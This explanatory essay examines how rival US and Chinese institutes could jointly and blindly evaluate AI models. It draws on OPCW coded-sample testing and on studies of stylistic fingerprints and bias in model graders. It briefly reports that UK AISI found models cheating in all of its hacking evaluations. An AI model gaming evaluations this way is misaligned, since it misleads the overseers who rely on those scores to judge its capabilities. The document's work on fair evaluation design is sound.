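The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, but the talks led to no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Talks resumed in 2026. After meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that month, both governments agreed to set up a channel for such notifications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

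In November, before the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

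Even exchanging methods could be useful, since comparing code was enough to explain Singapore's low score in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that the talks should start with how to test models for extreme risks, because tests in both countries are immature and mostly nonstandardized. But exchanging methods doesn't require either country to score the other's models, let alone publish the results.

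Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both countries the people who know how to test models often lack political authority, while the officials who have it lack the expertise. Finance officials, for example, can agree that testing matters, but they can't decide how many tokens an agent should get.

### A panel that includes both rivals

A panel that could measure bias on both sides would need at least CAISI, a Chinese institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a neutral chair that also scores the models. The panel would need to test models from a third country too.

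Open-weight models are the easiest to access. All three institutes could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, gpt-oss and a Mistral model and run them without permission. Closed models are much harder to access. American developers let CAISI and UK AISI test versions of their models without filters, but would be very unlikely to do the same for a Chinese state laboratory. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying the outputs of American models. China called this groundless, but American companies would still worry about giving a Chinese laboratory thousands of their models' answers.

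The chair alone could test the closed models and give the rivals only the scores. Testing the public versions, with filters on, would probably be fairest, since those are what customers can buy. The panel would then have to measure bias using only the open-weight models and treat the closed models' scores as the chair's own findings.

The tests have to stay secret, or developers will train on them. Each rival could write half of the tasks and give them to the chair, which would run them on its own servers. Before testing, each side could publish a digital fingerprint of its tasks, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The panel should then report results separately for each half. If American models led by 15 points on the American tasks and by 5 on the Chinese ones, readers would know how much of the lead depended on who wrote the tasks.

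If the chair holds all the tasks, the rivals can't score the models on them independently, so the panel would also need some public tasks that all three evaluators run themselves. Those public tasks would reveal home bias. The panel would do better to start with mathematics, programming and office work than with hacking or biological weapons, where sharing a good test could teach a rival something dangerous. It would also have to define cheating in advance, because a tester who decides afterwards which solutions count can easily favour one side. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

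The panel should publish each evaluator's scores under that evaluator's name and let any member add a written dissent, as judges at the International Court of Justice can. The K3 report gives a single set of results, so readers can't tell whether the British and American teams disagreed. No member should be able to block publication, because a government would be most tempted to do so when its own models had done badly.

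The median is a safer combined score than the average. In the invented example, the northern, southern and western evaluators gave the southern model 60, 75 and 72, for an average of 69 and a median of 72. If the southern evaluator had exaggerated by another 20 points, the average would have risen to almost 76, but the median would have stayed at 72.

The median is 72 in both cases because the neutral evaluator, who chairs the panel, gave that score. Whenever the two rivals err in opposite directions, the chair's score decides the result, so choosing the chair may be the hardest part of the negotiation. Singapore has the most relevant experience because it led or co-led all three of the network's exercises, but it belongs to a group that includes the United States and excludes China. Beijing could reasonably ask for a second neutral evaluator from its own organization. The panel could then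 also check the two neutral evaluators' results against each other.

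## Hiding the developer's identity from testers and graders

Rivals on a joint panel would find it harder to favor their own models if they didn't know whose answers they were grading. Governments that distrust each other already test for chemical weapons this way. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them, sends coded samples to national laboratories, including some in the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

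### Coded samples in chemical weapons testing

OPCW inspectors split each sample, such as soil, into eight portions. They give one to the inspected country as a reference, use two for on-site tests and set five aside, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. If the case needs outside analysis, at least two off-site laboratories each get a portion. Before that, the OPCW's center in the Netherlands gives the portions new codes, according to a diagram on the website of AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency.

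Each laboratory receives three containers without being told which is which, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. One holds the real sample, one is a blank that should contain no relevant chemical, and one is a control to which the OPCW has added a chemical. If a laboratory reported nothing in order to protect an ally, it would miss the chemical in the control, and the OPCW would notice. A laboratory that wanted to incriminate a rival might falsely report a nerve agent in the blank. The method works less well if the chemists can guess which container holds the real sample, which they probably can when one of them contains a rare nerve agent that has been in the news.

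Laboratories have to pass regular tests to take part. A laboratory gets an A if it finds every chemical that the OPCW added and a B if it misses one or reports one badly, and its last three grades must include at least two A's and nothing below a B. A laboratory that reports even one false positive fails the test and loses the right to analyze real samples (Blum and Mamidanna, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2014). In March 2026 there were 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). Both Russian laboratories had an A in each of their last three tests. One of the two American laboratories had a B, and so did the British one.

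These tests measure a laboratory's skill but not its honesty, because a dishonest laboratory would act honestly while being tested. The blanks, controls and second laboratory have to guard against dishonesty.

All this takes time, but it can be done within weeks. Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives the dates for the 2013 chemical attack in Syria. The samples reached the OPCW's laboratory late on August 30, and four outside laboratories sent preliminary results between September 8 and 10. Twenty-three days after the attack, the United Nations had its report, which confirmed the use of sarin.

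### The Salisbury samples

In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW for help, and two laboratories tested samples from the victims while two tested samples from the scene. They confirmed Britain's identification of the poison as a Novichok nerve agent.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then disputed Britain's account by announcing that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had also found BZ in the samples. He said NATO countries had stocked this incapacitating agent and Russia never had. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the chemical was an ingredient of BZ that the OPCW had put in the control to check the laboratories' work, and both laboratories had correctly reported it.

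This was harder to prove because the OPCW doesn't show member countries the laboratories' full reports, to avoid revealing who did the work. Spiez couldn't defend itself either, since its contract with the OPCW barred it from confirming or denying anything, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. Russia's foreign ministry was still skeptical after the explanation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018).

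Nothing in the dispute suggests that the laboratories got the chemistry wrong, so the blind protocol seems to have served its main purpose. But it couldn't stop a government from quoting part of a result out of context, or convince one that distrusted the people who held the codes. The OPCW could have strengthened its case by publishing a digital fingerprint of a note describing the control before the analysis began. After Lavrov's claim, it could have released the note, and anyone could have checked it against the fingerprint to confirm that it was written beforehand. An AI panel that plants control answers among the real ones should do the same.

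### Which parts of an AI test can be blind

The engineers who set up a model nearly always know which one it is. CAISI, for example, had to decide which version of GLM-5.2 to install, and it chose one with compressed weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Engineers can't make such a decision without knowing the model's name. Hiding the name could even make the test less fair, because they wouldn't know to use the developer's recommended settings.

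One team could set up the models, and a second team that sees only code names could run the rest of the evaluation and decide which failed runs to repeat. A reviewer who sees only an error log with the names removed has less opportunity to give a familiar model the benefit of the doubt. Response times and the format of tool calls may still reveal a model's identity to an experienced engineer.

Many scores involve no judgment, so they don't need a blind grader. On PortBench, a program counts how many hidden test cases the model's code passes, and on OTIS-AIME every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Blinding matters more for open-ended answers. CAISI used model graders to mark short answers to science questions and to decide whether models had fully complied with harmful requests about hacking and biology. There were only 30 hacking requests, so one misjudged answer changes a model's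 compliance rate by more than three percentage points.

### Recognizing a model by its style

An answer contains clues to which model wrote it, even without a name on it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). They trained a classifier to identify the model using 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the experiment with altered answers to see which clues the classifier needed.

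| What the classifier saw | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

Paraphrasing is therefore a poor way to hide the developer's identity, because it hardly lowers the classifier's accuracy and the model that does the rewording could soften a refusal or introduce a mistake. Summaries hide more but leave out much of what a grader is supposed to judge. Asking for plain text is easy and does little harm, but it doesn't hide much either. In a separate test with four smaller models, it reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%.

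Human graders would be much worse than the classifier at identifying the author, since they haven't studied thousands of labeled answers. A model grader might respond to the same patterns as the classifier without being asked to identify the author.

Style is also a less reliable sign of nationality than one might infer from these numbers. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data, then had the classifier choose which of the other models its answers most resembled. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT and 76% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model. A new Chinese model could therefore be mistaken for an American one, at least until graders had seen enough of its answers.

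The five chat models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be easier or harder to tell apart. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites other research in which a text's style revealed which model wrote it, even after paraphrasing or translation, so more than one experiment supports the finding.

Answers to political questions can reveal a model's origin more obviously. If an answer declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, or calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China, most graders will guess that a Chinese model wrote it. The panel can't edit this clue out, because it's what the test is meant to measure. Any grader would mark a clear refusal the same way, but a grader who recognizes the model from that refusal may then read its next, more ambiguous answer less charitably.

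Graders should see one answer at a time, in random order, with a new code for each answer instead of one code per model. They would still recognize a model's refusals but couldn't easily connect them with its other answers.

### Model graders and their own answers

A model grader may prefer answers that resemble its own. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 statements per topic on 24 political and social topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements, first with no information about the author and then with various author labels, some of them false.

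Without labels, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of author and grader. O3-mini and Mistral's model rated their own statements slightly higher than the other models' statements. The gaps were larger on some topics, as these ratings of statements about healthcare systems show.

| Grader | o3-mini's statements | DeepSeek's statements | Grok 2's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.0 | | 88.5 |
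| DeepSeek | | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| Grok 2 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 89.8 |

O3-mini rated its own statements 6.5 points above Grok's, but Grok also rated o3-mini's statements 5 points above its own. Both graders apparently found Grok's statements less agreeable, so only the remaining 1.5 points could be their combined preference for their own statements. The same calculation for DeepSeek and Grok leaves 0.7 points. Both remainders are small enough to be due to chance. A study that used o3-mini as its only grader would have overstated the bias by a factor of four or more.

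The gap was much larger for statements about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek's average agreement was 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok's. Some of Grok's statements argued for Taiwan's independence, so DeepSeek was probably reacting to their content, which it could do without knowing or guessing who had written them. Hiding the author can't correct a grader's political slant, so panels grading such questions need members from several countries.

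These ratings measure agreement with opinions, so they don't show how much a model grader would favor its own answers to science questions or its own refusals of harmful requests. A panel would have to measure that separately for each grader and each type of test.

### What a nationality label does

Germani and Spitale also found that all four grading models agreed with a statement less when told that "a person from China" had written it. Across all topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by 6.2 points compared with unlabeled statements. The effect was larger for international politics.

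| Grader | Change in agreement on international politics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was the harshest toward the Chinese label, which is the opposite of home bias. For example, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale think the models were judging whether a statement fits its supposed author, rather than showing hostility to Chinese people.

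The direction of the effect also depended on the topic. Grok's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements labeled as Chinese and slightly less with those labeled as American.

An AI institute can avoid this for free by leaving out the label. Adding a fixed number of points to Chinese models' scores wouldn't correct for it, because the right number would differ by topic and by grader. Labels that named a developer's model might have less effect than these did, since agreement changed by less than one point on average when the graders were told only that an AI model had written a statement.

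A press release on the German science news service idw recommends running the same grading with and without the source shown. An institute that has already published results could do this with its old transcripts. If removing the model's name changed the scores, the name had affected the grading. If the scores stayed the same, bias would still be possible, because the grader might have recognized the model by its style.

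### A blind protocol for AI evaluations

A panel could combine these precautions as follows.

| Step | Main cost | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| An independent operator runs the models and keeps the codes | Staff, servers and agreement between the rivals | The operator's choices in setting up the models |
| The panel seals the questions and grading rules in advance | Nobody can repair a bad question later | Slant in the original questions |
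| Graders see single answers in plain text, with random codes | Some programming, and less context for the grader | Clues from style and refusals |
| The operator mixes in control answers | Experts must write them and agree on the marks | Slant that the experts share |
| Models from several countries grade every answer | Several times the grading bill | Slant that all the models share |
| People from several countries check a sample | Hundreds of hours of work | The checkers' own politics |

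The control answers would work like the OPCW's blanks and controls. For the political test, experts could write some answers that repeat Beijing's claims in the style of an American model, and others that avoid those claims in the style of a Chinese one. A grader that judges style instead of content would get these wrong. The panel could also use these answers to screen graders before hiring or deploying them. A rule as strict as the OPCW's would be unworkable, because the AI graders in the international network's 2025 exercise disagreed with human graders on about a quarter of answers.

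Using several model graders is cheap. If ten models answer CAISI's original 190 political questions and three models grade every answer, the 5,700 gradings would cost only $570 even at ten cents each. The panel should publish each grader's marks separately and recalculate the results without the marks graders gave to their own developers' models. Adding graders doesn't help with a bias they all have, such as the one Germani and Spitale found against Chinese authors.

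Human checks are where the money goes. Suppose a person and a model grader each mark answers as pass or fail and disagree on a quarter of them. The difference between their marks then has a standard deviation of about 50 points. If people check 200 answers from each country's models, the smallest national bias in the grader that they would probably detect is:

2.8 × 50 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 14 points

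The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias, as in the earlier calculation for evaluators. Detecting a bias of 5 points would take about 1,600 answers from each country. At five minutes per answer, one checker would need almost 270 hours to grade the 3,200 answers from two countries. The panel also needs checkers from at least two countries to notice if one checker is biased. The panel could save time by checking mostly answers on which the model graders disagree, but it should include some on which they agree, or it will miss mistakes that all the model graders make.

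To test whether the blinding worked, the panel can also ask graders to guess each model's country after marking. With 400 guesses between two countries, a score above 55% correct would be hard to explain by luck. If the graders guess well, the panel can compare the marks of those who guessed different countries for the same answer. A grader who is harsher than her colleagues only on answers she believes are Chinese is probably reacting to the country.

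Once all the marks are final, the operator should reveal which model each code stands for and publish every score under the model's name, because anonymity is useful only during grading. Figure skating's secret marks were a mistake because they hid which judge gave each mark, while the judges still knew which skater they were grading.

A panel could hardly recruit people to read thousands of answers within the 72 hours that CNAS proposes. It could publish the scores from automatic tests first, with a clear note that the blind-graded results would follow a few weeks later.

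The operator is the hardest part to find. In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation, a program that does some of the operator's job. According to the program's road map (NIST, 2026), outside organizations supply test data that nobody else has seen, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment that keeps the data away from the developers. The first three tests cover quantum devices, human genetics and emergencies in camera images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists a numerical error measure for each, which leaves little room for a grader's opinion.

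This design keeps the test questions from developers so they can't train their models on them. It doesn't address home bias, because testers can still see who developed each model. NIST could identify each model by a code until the scores are final. Little else would need to change, since NIST already plans to publish the results by name.

NIST's *FAQs* say that anyone who accepts the rules can take part, so the program could in principle include Chinese models and test data from third countries. At launch, the program had results for only one example model. NIST describes itself as a neutral third party, which is reasonable when it compares two American companies. But Beijing would probably not trust NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, with the codes.
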